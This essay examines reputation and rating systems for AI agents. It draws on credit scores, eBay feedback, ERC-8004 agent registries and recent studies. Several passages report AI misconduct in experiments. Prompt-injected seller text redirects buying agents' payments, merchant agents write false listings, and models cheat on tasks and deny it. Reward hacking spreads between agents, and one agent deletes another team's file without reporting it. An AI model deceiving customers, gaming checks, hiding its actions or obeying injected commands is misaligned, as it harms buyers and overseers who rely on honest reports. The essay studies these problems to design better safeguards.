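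In 2007 companies began selling places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice known as "piggybacking". The cardholder gets part of the customer's fee. The customer never receives a card or the account number, so the cardholder doesn't risk paying for the customer's purchases.

*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) estimates how much piggybacking could raise credit scores, using 232,467 credit records from 2003 and a scoring model built by Federal Reserve staff. The model's scores run from 0 to 100 and show the percentage of people with the same score or a lower one. The researchers added to every record an imaginary authorized-user account that had been open since 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They chose an unusually good account to estimate the most that a customer could gain.

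Piggybacking helped people with little credit history much more than people with a bad one. The average score rose by 6.9 points, but people whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points from an average of 37.9, and those with at most two accounts of their own rose from 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, whom lenders consider most likely to default, moved up to near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers became prime. Only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent missed payments moved up to near-prime.

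The researchers then rebuilt the model without any authorized-user accounts and tested both versions on loans opened in the second half of 2003. One standard measure of how well a model separates good borrowers from bad fell from 57.1 to 57.0, and another fell from 2.52 to 2.51. The drop was generally larger for people with short credit histories or few accounts, the groups that could gain most from piggybacking.

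These records date from before companies began selling places on strangers' accounts, so most of the shared accounts were probably genuine. A borrower whose spouse or parent pays bills on time may really be a better risk. The study doesn't show how many people later paid to piggyback, and the researchers thought such people would be difficult or impossible to identify from credit files.

VantageScore responded by leaving out authorized-user accounts. Fair Isaac, which makes the FICO score, had counted them like any other account but revised its model to give them less weight. Neither approach separates customers from spouses, since a lender could do that only by knowing whether the borrower has a real financial relationship with the cardholder.

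### Why a market in names can be useful

A ban on trading reputations would also cover ordinary business sales. A restaurant owner who retires can usually sell the restaurant with its name, and part of the price reflects customers' trust in the name. Steven Tadelis studied such sales in *What's in a Name?* (1999). In his model, some sellers are better than others, and customers can see each name's past results but not when the name changes owner. Tadelis showed that under these conditions good names have a price and there is always an active market for them.

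That price gives an owner a reason to protect the name, even shortly before retiring. The seller in the earlier example could gain an extra 50 from one fraud. If the seller is about to retire and can't sell the name, they lose nothing by committing the fraud. But if a clean name would sell for 60 and a name with a fresh complaint would be worthless, the fraud leaves the seller 10 worse off. In a 2002 paper, Tadelis added a choice of effort to the model and found that the market for names gives old sellers the same incentive to work hard as young ones. Such a market could therefore discourage some exit fraud, which a fee for new names can't do.

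Buyers of a name must be able to see complaints about it before paying, or the seller can cheat customers and then sell the name at full price. In Tadelis's model, customers must also be unaware of the sale, because if they noticed it and treated the new owner as a newcomer, the name would be worth no more than a new one.

When customers can't see that a name has been sold, bad sellers can buy good names too. Tadelis proved that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy them. If only good sellers did, customers would be sure that anyone using a purchased name was good, and they would dismiss failures as bad luck. A bad seller would then profit from the name as much as a good seller would, and would have more reason to buy it, because a good seller has a better chance of building a good name from scratch.

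In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), George Mailath and Larry Samuelson model a market with competent firms, which can choose to work hard, and inept firms, which can't do good work. When a firm leaves, newcomers of both types compete for its name, and customers can't see the change of owner. Competent newcomers are most likely to buy an average name, because they can improve it. Inept ones do better by buying an excellent name and running it down, or by buying a poor one. Hidden changes of owner also have a benefit in the model, because customers can never be certain that a firm is still competent, so a competent firm has to keep proving itself.

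Thieves would also compete for the best names. In the earlier example based on the model by Gatta and colleagues, one fraud committed with the best record earned an impatient agent more than a lifetime of honest work, but earned a patient agent less. A thief could therefore outbid an impatient honest buyer but not a patient one.

In an experiment by Thomas Pfeiffer and colleagues (2012), participants played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or cheat, and could buy and sell reputations earned in the game. Trading reputations increased cooperation in some versions of the game and reduced it in others.

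### What happens when an ERC-8004 agent changes hands

The August 2025 draft of ERC-8004, by De Rossi and colleagues, listed transferable agents only as a possible future direction. A later draft on Ethereum's site made each agent a standard token that people can browse and transfer with existing apps. According to Quicknode, the standard doesn't use nontransferable tokens because some transfers are legitimate, such as when one company takes over another's agent.

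When an owner transfers an agent, the contract records the new owner and clears the agent's wallet address. This stops the previous owner's wallet from signing or receiving payments as the agent's official wallet. The new owner has to register a wallet and prove control of it with a signature. The agent's existing feedback stays attached to its number, with no mark to show that a previous owner earned it.

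A later customer can find the transfer in the public log, along with the cleared wallet and any new link to a registration file. A rating service can compare dates in the log to separate the previous owner's feedback from the new owner's. But the registry's averaging function doesn't take a date or an owner as input, and the data fields that Xiong and colleagues list for a stored rating include neither. Another smart contract that reads the stored feedback therefore can't determine which owner earned a rating.

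The ban on rating one's own agent has a similar gap. It applies only to the owner and operators at the time of the rating, so someone can praise an agent and then acquire it. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found one rating whose author was also the agent's owner. The contract should have blocked a rating by the current owner, so the reviewer may have acquired the agent later.

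Liu's data cover the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all registered within eight hours on 29 January 2026. Over roughly the next two weeks, 1,816 of them changed hands in 1,961 transfers. About 83% of the transfers happened within a day and a half of the first registration, before most agents could have earned a reputation. Ten weeks after launch, only 628 of the 10,000 had any feedback.

Many of these transfers were probably not sales. Platforms often register agents and then pass them on to users, as Nookplot did with almost 7,000 agents on Base. Execution Market, another platform on Base, registered 194 agents and sent 125 of them to 40 addresses. Neither Liu nor Xiong and colleagues report sale prices, so their data don't show how many of the transfers were sales or whether anyone paid extra for good ratings.

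The registry can also fail to record a real change of control. An owner can give the buyer the private key to the wallet that holds the agent. *ERC-8217* (Makeig, 2026) proposes a more open arrangement, in which control of an agent follows ownership of another token, such as a collectible character. When someone sells the character, the buyer gains control of the agent, but the owner listed under ERC-8004 stays the same. Someone who knows about the link can check who owns the character, but a service that tracks only ERC-8004 transfers would miss the sale.

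Another design, ERC-8181, places an agent's token in an account that the token itself controls, so that no person owns it. But someone can still buy permission to operate the agent. Ethernal, which says the design ends the transfer problem because there is nothing left to sell, gives an example in which a competitor offers $50,000 and receives that permission. The agent keeps its address and reputation, and customers have to check a separate history of permissions to notice the change.

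### Blocking transfers, resetting records and marking sales

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension of ERC-8004, would prevent transfers so that nobody could sell an earned reputation to a successor. RNWY, a company that sells identity services for agents, instead offers a second, nontransferable token. If the owner sells the agent, this token stays in the old wallet, so customers can see that the owner has changed. Neither method detects the sale of a private key.

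A registry could also allow transfers but reset the agent's record each time. This would lower the price an honest owner could get for the business. If newcomers again go five periods without the usual income of 10, the buyer would too, and would therefore offer about 50 less. The clean name that was worth 60 would now sell for 10, and the retiring seller could again gain more from a 50-point fraud than from an honest sale.

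A reset would also affect owners who aren't selling anything, such as one who moves an agent to a safer wallet after a security scare. It also must not become an easy way to erase complaints. If a reset agent kept its old registration date and looked more established than a new one, a principal could clear the agent's record by transferring it between two of the principal's own wallets, and the agent would still benefit from its age.

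Marking the sale would do less damage. A rating service could show the transfer date and separate scores for before and after it. Customers could then use escrow or place small orders until the new owner had a record. They could also give the old ratings some weight if they had evidence that the same software and staff were still doing the work. The seller would probably still get a lower price, because some customers would be wary of any new owner.

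A mark doesn't stop an owner from cheating customers just before selling the agent. The buyer could guard against this by putting part of the price in escrow until the last customers have had time to complain. The seller would then lose money if they did.

All these rules give owners a reason to hide sales, and a full reset gives them the strongest one. In the example, an owner who sells openly under a reset rule gets 10, while one who secretly hands over the private key could get up to 60. The seller may have kept a copy of the key and could later take the agent back. The buyer can reduce that risk by moving the agent to a new wallet, but the registry would record the move as a transfer.

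## Biased, inflated and missing ratings

A score can mislead even if real customers wrote every rating and the seller never changed hands. Customers may hold back criticism because they fear retaliation or feel sorry for the seller, or they may not leave a rating. AI agents could report on every purchase, which would remove some of this bias, but they often can't tell whether the work they bought was good.

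### Retaliation between buyers and sellers

In eBay's early years, buyers and sellers could publicly criticise each other. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) examined a large set of sales from 1999 in *Trust among strangers in internet transactions*. Users left feedback more than half the time, though they gained little by it, and almost all of it was positive. Buyers and sellers also tended to give each other matching ratings, which suggests that users returned both praise and complaints.

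A buyer who received a broken camera therefore put their own record at risk by complaining first, because the seller could retaliate with a negative rating. Waiting for the seller to rate first was safer, and not rating at all was safer still. Sellers' scores helped predict their later performance, but Resnick and Zeckhauser found that positive ratings minus negative ones was far from the best predictor available.

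In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels tested remedies in laboratory markets. One hid both ratings until both sides had submitted them, and another gave buyers an extra rating that sellers couldn't answer. Such changes made the ratings more accurate, and participants trusted each other more and traded more efficiently.

eBay went further in 2008 and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. The overall quality of the marketplace improved. The economists Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl found that buyers became more satisfied, especially with sellers who had been rated poorly before, and that sellers didn't leave in greater numbers. This suggests that the worse sellers started to behave better. The price was that honest sellers could no longer use a bad rating to warn each other about a bad buyer.

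Agents could bring retaliation back. Under ERC-8004, a rating becomes public as soon as the blockchain records it. A principal could program its agent to answer every complaint with a bad rating for the complainer's agent, and each of these ratings would cost less than a cent on Base.

### Counting the sales that nobody rated

Suppose two eBay sellers each have a 99% positive score, from 99 positive ratings and one negative. The first made 110 sales and the second made 198, so about half of the second seller's customers left no rating. Nosko and Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, accounted for missing ratings by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, which gives the first seller 90% and the second 50%.

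*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) points out that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. A seller whose customers leave unusually few ratings has therefore probably disappointed more of them. A single missing rating is weak evidence, since many satisfied customers don't bother to leave one.

Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure by changing eBay's search ranking so that some buyers saw more listings from sellers who scored well on it. According to Chicago Booth's *making bid for more accurate ebay seller profiles*, these buyers were significantly more likely than a control group to buy on eBay again. The result matters to eBay because a buyer who has one bad experience may blame the whole site and leave. Other sellers then lose a customer too, so the bad seller bears only part of the loss.

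The measure probably worked better because buyers and sellers couldn't see it. If eBay had displayed it, sellers would have had a reason to pester customers who hadn't left a rating to leave a good one.

ERC-8004 stores feedback but not sales, so a rating service can't calculate this share from the registry alone. It would have to link payments to individual agents, which is often impossible.

### Why ratings keep rising

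Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers. The share of jobs rated five stars rose from about a third to about 85% in less than ten years.

Public scores may have risen because freelancers improved, so the researchers looked for other evidence of quality. Employers' written comments had become more positive, but less so than their star ratings. The marketplace had also begun asking employers for a private rating that the freelancer wouldn't see. These ratings were much more candid than the public ones and better at predicting how a freelancer would do on later jobs. Neither better work nor changes in who used the marketplace could fully explain the rise in public scores.

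The researchers think ratings rise because employers don't like to harm freelancers, and a mediocre rating does more harm as the average rises. A four is harmless when most freelancers have three or four stars, but it can lose someone their next job when almost everyone has five. Employers therefore give fives, which pushes the average up further, until everyone gets five stars however well they did the job.

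When the marketplace showed employers averages of the private ratings, employers used these averages to choose whom to hire. This made the private ratings more useful, but it also meant that a candid rating could again hurt the worker who received it.

### Payment records instead of opinions

Credit scores avoid most of these problems because they are based on automated monthly reports of whether borrowers paid, not on lenders' opinions of them. Borrowers can't retaliate with a rating of their own. The reports also cover on-time payments, so the record has no gap when a lender has nothing to complain about.

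Millions of American adults have no credit file, or one too thin to score, often because they have never borrowed from a lender that reports to the credit bureaus. Lenders in the United States choose whether to report. Most landlords don't report, though they could confirm years of on-time rent. Some credit reports also contain errors, as the FTC study mentioned earlier found.

Borrowers can also raise their credit scores without becoming more likely to repay. Someone who pays down a credit card just before the bank reports the balance looks less indebted, even if they run the balance up again the next day. Borrowers can also piggyback on a stranger's account by being added as an authorized user, so that the account's history counts toward their own score.

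Payment records suit lending because lenders want to predict repayment. Someone buying a translation wants to know whether it will be accurate, and a record that earlier buyers paid is much weaker evidence of that.

### AI agents as raters

An AI agent can rate every purchase within seconds of receiving it. If every buyer's agent did this, no ratings would be missing. Buyers could also tell their agents to ignore the seller's feelings when rating.

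But the agent has to be able to judge the work. It can test code or check that a file opens. To check a summary of a court ruling, it has to read the ruling, which may be most of the work it is paying for.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four AI models, acting as buyers, choose between an honest product listing and one for the same product with false features added. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the false listing at least 95% of the time. Gemma-3-27B chose it least often, but still 80% of the time when it contained one false feature, and more often when it contained several. The models had no way to check the features, so preferring the longer list was reasonable. An agent that rated the product without testing it would make the same mistake and give the dishonest seller a good score.

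### AI agents as readers of ratings

Buying agents seem to rely on ratings more heavily than people do. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and found that ratings, prices and persuasive wording all affected their choices far more than they affected people's. Price nearly decided the choice when products had equal ratings, but mattered less when the ratings differed. Small differences in inflated ratings could therefore redirect a large share of agents' purchases.

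AI buyers also respond to the number of reviews, which sellers can increase by buying fake ones. Estimates in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) imply that doubling a product's reviews raised its odds of being chosen by about a third when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, and by about two thirds when GPT-4.1 was.

A seller may not even need reviews to sway an AI buyer. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more an AI buyer would pay for a product when its description contained one additional sentence. They showed a model two products with the same price, star rating, review count and specifications, added the sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

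For GPT-4o, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a 12.9% higher price. A claim to be the number one model with over 100,000 customers offset 21.4%, and a recommendation by unnamed "audio experts" offset 19.8% on headphones. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 1.8%, 8.0% and 1.6%. Some of the difference reflects how strongly each model reacts to price. Nova Micro, for example, kept choosing the product with the strong popularity claims at more than double the price, but it also often chose the more expensive of two identical products.

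The models couldn't verify any of these sentences. In the postcard experiment, human bidders paid an estimated 8.1% more when the seller had about 2,000 good ratings. GPT-4o gave a seller's unsupported claim more weight than those bidders gave a long record, though the goods and methods were too different for a strict comparison.

Sellers can also write instructions to the buying agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, talked to the businesses' agents and paid one of them. The market had no rating system, so the researchers put fake awards and invented reviews into some businesses' descriptions. Other descriptions contained text that looked like a system command and told agents to choose that business.

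Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted most attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable, and fake commands often redirected all their payments to the manipulator. All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist better. A seller could presumably hide similar commands in the work it delivers to influence its rating.

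Every model in the simulation also favored the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This would limit the value of any score, because a good rating doesn't help a seller much if the buyer has already accepted someone else's offer.

Agents can also fail to use what they learn from their own purchases. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had four customers and four experts, all GPT-5.1 agents, trade with each other for 16 rounds. Each customer had a small problem or a big one, and only the expert knew which. A cheap treatment fixed only small problems. Experts instructed to maximise their own income almost always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price.

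In half of these markets, customers could recognise the experts they had used before, but they kept buying from ones who had cheated them when the price was low enough. The four customers together earned an average of $55, compared with $160 when the experts were anonymous. They would have earned $102 by buying nothing. When the experts had no stated goal, customers instead earned more when they could recognise experts ($184) than when they couldn't ($103). Each average comes from only 15 markets, but together the results suggest that a record of past dealings doesn't reliably help customers.

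Even accurate ratings may not stop sellers from cheating. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which GPT-4o agents learned each product's true quality after buying it and could rate the seller accordingly. A seller earned $4 by selling a high-quality product honestly and $6 by passing off a poor one as high-quality. On average, 46 of 357 sales were counterfeit. When sellers could also put up a stake that a cheated buyer could claim, counterfeits fell to 14 of 462 sales. The researchers ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely between runs.

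### Penalising lies without knowing the truth

A marketplace usually can't check sellers' claims, so it has to rely on complaints, some of which are mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for this situation. They simulated a market in which AI merchants wrote their own product listings. Even when the merchants were instructed to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

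Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which recovers slowly over time. If D is the share of the merchant's customers who complain in a round, the merchant loses

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The threshold τ protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints, because a merchant whose complaint rate is below τ loses nothing. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied customers complained by mistake, and the researchers set τ at 7.5%.

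The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty larger for merchants with better reputations. The researchers assume that customers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. They set λ at about 3.6 to compensate. If 20% of customers complain, a merchant with a reputation of 0.9 loses 0.53c, while one with a reputation of 0.2 loses 0.22c, where c sets how harsh the marketplace's penalties are overall.

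They tested the penalty with four models as merchants, using product data from real brands. Honest merchants kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a flat penalty without a threshold and 96% under three established methods. The new penalty also gave the best overall result for all four models, counting both misled customers and honest merchants' lost sales. Much of this protection came from sending fewer customers to merchants with low reputations.

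The penalty alone barely reduced lying. The merchants changed their behaviour only when the researchers added a short note to the merchants' instructions after each fall in reputation. The note told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider recent changes that might have hurt them, but it didn't mention honesty. With the note and a memory of earlier falls, the share of false features dropped by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note added at the same times had almost no effect.

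Outside a simulation, the merchant's principal would have to install this note. A principal who is losing sales might want to, but one who plans to leave soon would not.

The method also depends on honest complaints. If merchants' lies produce hardly more complaints than their mistakes, the penalty stops working. A merchant that calculated perfectly could also tell just enough lies to stay below the threshold. Models that the researchers told to try this lied too much and lost their reputations. The tests didn't include competitors using fake buyers, who could push an honest merchant's complaints above 7.5%.

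### A score based on completed transactions

*SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) proposes a score for AI agents that resembles a credit score because it uses completed transactions instead of opinions. Stone, of SwarmSync.AI, published it as an Internet-Draft, which any individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft isn't a standard, and its expiry date was in September 2026.

The score covers the last 90 days. It counts browser tasks that a logging system has verified and sales that settled through the payment protocol AP2. If the agent attempted B browser tasks and P sales, and b and p are the shares that succeeded, then

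score = 400 × b × min(1, B/100) + 600 × p × min(1, P/50).

In Stone's example, an agent completed 76 of 80 browser tasks and 38 of 40 sales. It gets 304 points for the tasks and 456 for the sales, for a total of 760 out of 1,000.

The terms B/100 and P/50 are meant to stop an agent from getting a high score after one lucky success. But up to 50 sales, p × P is the number of successful sales, so each success adds 12 points and failures subtract none. An agent that settles all 40 of its sales gets 480 points, and so does one that settles 40 of 50.

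The formula presumably counts a dissatisfied buyer who doesn't dispute the payment as a success, although Nosko and Tadelis found that silence on eBay was often a bad sign. It also ignores the price of each sale, as eBay's score did. Stone lists cheap transactions, easy tasks and buyer accounts controlled by the seller as known ways to manipulate the score. The draft refers readers to a later section for full coverage of these attacks, but that section doesn't discuss them.

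Manipulation would pay because a higher score reduces the share of the buyer's money held in escrow. That share is 1 − score/1,250, with a minimum of 25%. On a $1,000 job, an agent with 700 points receives $560 before delivering anything, and one with 1,000 points receives $750. An agent could build up its score with tiny sales to its principal's accounts, accept several large jobs at once and disappear with the advance payments.

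Stone wants buyers to be able to check the score on a certificate without contacting the company that issued it. But the draft uses the same secret key to sign certificates and to check them, so anyone who can check a score could also forge one.

### Separate records for different kinds of work

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent can raise its success rate by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A single score doesn't show that the agent has avoided harder work. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a separate record for each kind of work that also shows how the results were checked. Passing a review by an expert who tries to break the work would count for more than passing an automated test.

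In AgentReputation's example, a client needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and 10 security tasks that only automated scanners checked. Agent β has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers approved 85% of the audits. An overall score would probably favour α. Under AgentReputation, the client ignores the debugging records and prefers β, or demands a larger stake from α.

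Dividing the record leaves less evidence in each part. An 85% success rate over 30 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 94%. α's 92% over 500 debugging tasks narrows the range to between about 89% and 94%, but it measures success at debugging, not auditing.

Someone also has to decide which tasks to group together and how much each kind of check should count. Chishti and colleagues leave both questions open and haven't tested the design. ERC-8004's tags could label the kind of work, but reviewers already mix different scales under the same tag. Agents and reviewers could agree to approve bad work, so Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers at random and having other reviewers repeat important checks.

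Separate records would make every agent a newcomer whenever it tries a new kind of work. Agent α could start with lower-stakes security jobs and build a record under expert review. A client with a $10 million program would still have to turn it away or ask for a large deposit, even if its 500 debugging tasks had made it a good auditor.

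## Who or what an AI agent's record should belong to

Agent β's 30 expert-reviewed audits would be poor evidence about its next audit if β had since switched to a cheaper model. An agent that translates contracts might combine a model from one company, instructions written by its principal, a legal dictionary from another company and a wallet for its earnings. The principal can change each of these separately, so a rating service has to decide which of them it is scoring.

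### Five things a record could describe

| Record belongs to | What it helps predict | How a principal can escape a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | Whether the person holding the key pays and delivers | Open a new wallet |
| Configuration (model, instructions and tools together) | How well the agent will do a similar job | Make a trivial change and register as new |
| Model version | Abilities and faults common to all agents that use it | Name one model and run another |
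| Principal | Honesty, care and willingness to give refunds | Trade through a front person or a new company |
| Developer of the model | How well the company's models behave in general | Switch to another developer's model |

Wallets are the easiest to score because blockchains publish their payments. In the online discussion of *ERC-8259*, a draft Ethereum standard for agents' identities and scores, a rating service called Agent Health Monitor reports that it has scored about 20,000 agents' wallets. It rates a wallet's behavior without examining the model behind it. A wallet's payment history doesn't show whether its owner has replaced the translation model.

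The configuration is closest to what a buyer wants to know about, because instructions can matter as much as the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. The cheating rate was 33.0% without a warning and 8.5% with the strictest warning, so two agents that use the same model can deserve different scores. Warnings increased cheating in four models, however, so the effect of an instruction can also depend on the model.

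No configuration record can show whether the principal plans to disappear with customers' money next week, because the principal could run excellent software until the day of the theft. A buyer therefore needs at least two records, one for the software and one for the principal. The software's record matters more than the principal's for a two-cent summary, but less for a job that requires $10,000 in advance.

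### A different model behind the same name

Sellers have a reason to switch secretly to a cheaper model, since doing so increases their profit on every sale. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official versions are unavailable. They tested 24 models offered by three popular resellers. Their main method was to send a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those of known models.

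Eleven of the 24 failed this test, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. These were unofficial resellers, so the failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary sellers of AI services.

A model's apparent identity was also an unreliable guide to its quality. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-Flash matched the right model in the fingerprint test, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine why. A "GPT-4o-mini" that answered like the small model Qwen2.5-7B might have gone unnoticed on a science test, where the two models score 45% and 43%, though they score 14% and 3% on a harder mathematics test.

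Zhang and colleagues measured the fingerprint test's errors on three honest services and three dishonest ones that they had set up. The test wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed the dishonest ones 5% of the time. The corresponding rates for a second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, were 4.67% and 18.67%.

Even with the better of these methods, many of the sellers flagged would be honest if cheating were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sellers secretly use a cheaper model. The fingerprint test would catch about 48 of them, but it would also flag about 29 of the 950 honest sellers, so more than a third of those flagged would be honest. A marketplace should investigate a seller who fails the test before punishing them.

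A seller can make detection harder by using the cheap model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each of the seller's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest sellers use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, so the test first corrects for shifts that affect all the answers. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.

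Across 26 honest services, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model supplied a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected essentially none. An adapted version of the earlier method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) failed to detect 10% substitution in either of the two main settings used to compare the methods.

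Sellers can also try to defeat the tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a seller could recognise standard test questions and send only those to the real model. They also found that text classifiers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, at distinguishing a model from a compressed version that is cheaper to run.

All of these methods examine a model's direct answers. A customer of the contract-translating agent instead sees text that the principal's instructions and tools have shaped, which would make a substitution harder to recognise. API-TAIL also requires a copy of the model, so outsiders can't use it to check models that developers keep private.

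### Tying a record to a fingerprint of the software

A registry could record a hash of the software instead of guessing the model from its answers. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. ERC-8259 would store a hash of the agent's model along with the agent's wallet and creator.

Participants in the draft's discussion disagree about what should happen to an agent's record after an update. One suggests the simplest rule would be to prohibit upgrades, so each new model starts its reputation "from scratch". This would prevent a principal from building a good record with an expensive model and then using that record to sell the work of a cheaper one.

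It would also penalize honest updates. Suppose an agent does ten jobs a week and its principal updates the model every four weeks. No version would have a record of more than 40 jobs. If 38 of the 40 succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one job in six to one in seventy. Each version would also start with the low trust that markets give newcomers, so a principal might put off fixing a security flaw to keep the old record.

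*ERC-8259* suggests linking each version to the one before it and letting the new version inherit part of the old reputation. The size of that part matters a lot. Suppose 95% of an old version's 200 jobs succeeded, but only six of the new version's first ten did. If old jobs count in full, the agent's success rate is 93%. If each counts as a tenth of a job, it is 83%. Showing the two versions' rates separately, as 95% and 60%, would warn the buyer more clearly than either combined figure.

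*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) gives each agent one permanent identity that lasts through every update. Each change to an agent's manifest, the file that describes its abilities and how to reach it, produces a new hash and version number, and the registry keeps the old ones. A new agent must complete a sample task inside secure hardware to get "verified" status, and must renew its registration periodically. An update therefore doesn't restart the agent's record, but a buyer still has to decide which earlier results apply to the current version.

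A hash is also reliable only if something checks that it matches the agent that is running. The registration function in ERC-8259 accepts a hash and a signature but doesn't confirm which model is producing the agent's answers. TessIndex hashes the agent's description, and the listed core fields don't include its model. If the agent rents its model from another company, the principal could apparently switch to a cheaper one without changing the hash. Many principals couldn't supply a hash of the model anyway, because they rent access and never receive the file. Hardware attestation can provide part of the missing check.

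After an update, a score should at least distinguish an agent with little evidence from one with evidence of bad behavior. ERC-8259's example rules let a contract reject any agent that scores below 300 out of 1,000. If new versions started at zero, a contract using that rule would reject them along with known thieves. Agent Health Monitor therefore attaches a confidence level to each score, with "insufficient" as the lowest. A buyer can then offer an agent with insufficient evidence a small job instead of rejecting it.

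### A thousand copies of one fault

When many agents run the same model, their records are also not independent. Suppose 1,000 agents all use one model to review contracts, and it misreads a rare type of liability clause. All 1,000 can have excellent records until the clause becomes common, and then they will all misread it.

Statisticians use a simple formula to describe how overlap reduces evidence. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average result of n agents is only as informative as that of

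n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent agents. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. Adding 9,000 more agents would still leave about ten. The correlation here is only an illustration, and it would be higher for some kinds of work than for others.

Shared faults also weaken the common precaution of hiring several agents to check each other. If three agents each independently miss 5% of errors, all three miss about one error in 8,000. If they share the same blind spot, all three miss one in 20. A buyer who wants independent checks needs to know which models the agents use, which a list of wallets or company names doesn't show.

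Using models from different developers helps less if the models share a fault. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. The agents could see teammates' earlier submissions and cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

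An agent's record from working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in a group. Vaid also found that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. If the same happens in markets, other agents could learn a trick from a public complaint that describes it in detail.

Shared models do have one advantage for a reputation system. When one agent's failure reveals a fault in the model, a registry that records which agents use that model can warn the customers of all those agents at once.

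### Developers' names and independent tests

A buyer who knows nothing about an agent might rely on the reputation of the company that developed its model. Results from the security company Gray Swan show how misleading that can be. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It has covered 20 models so far. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

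OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The three Google results average about 30%, which isn't close to any of them.

A developer's name can help a buyer who has no other information, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But a result for the exact model version is much better.

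Independent tests are especially useful for newcomers. Gray Swan tests new model releases and publishes the results, so an agent that has never had a customer can still point to evidence about its model. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Each test applies to every agent that uses that version of the model, which spreads the cost over many small sellers.

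The test result could serve as a starting score that real jobs gradually replace. Suppose an agent uses a model that behaved honestly in 92% of test runs, and a marketplace gives that result the weight of 20 jobs. If the agent behaves honestly in 16 of its first 20 real jobs, its score falls to (18.4 + 16)/40, or 86%. After 500 real jobs, the test would carry only about 4% of the weight in the score.

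The marketplace would have to choose the weight carefully, because Gray Swan doesn't test each seller's own instructions and tools. Kouremetis found that instructions alone can raise or lower cheating rates. A model with a low cheating rate may still translate badly. And a seller could claim the test result of a good model while running a worse one.

### Making someone answerable

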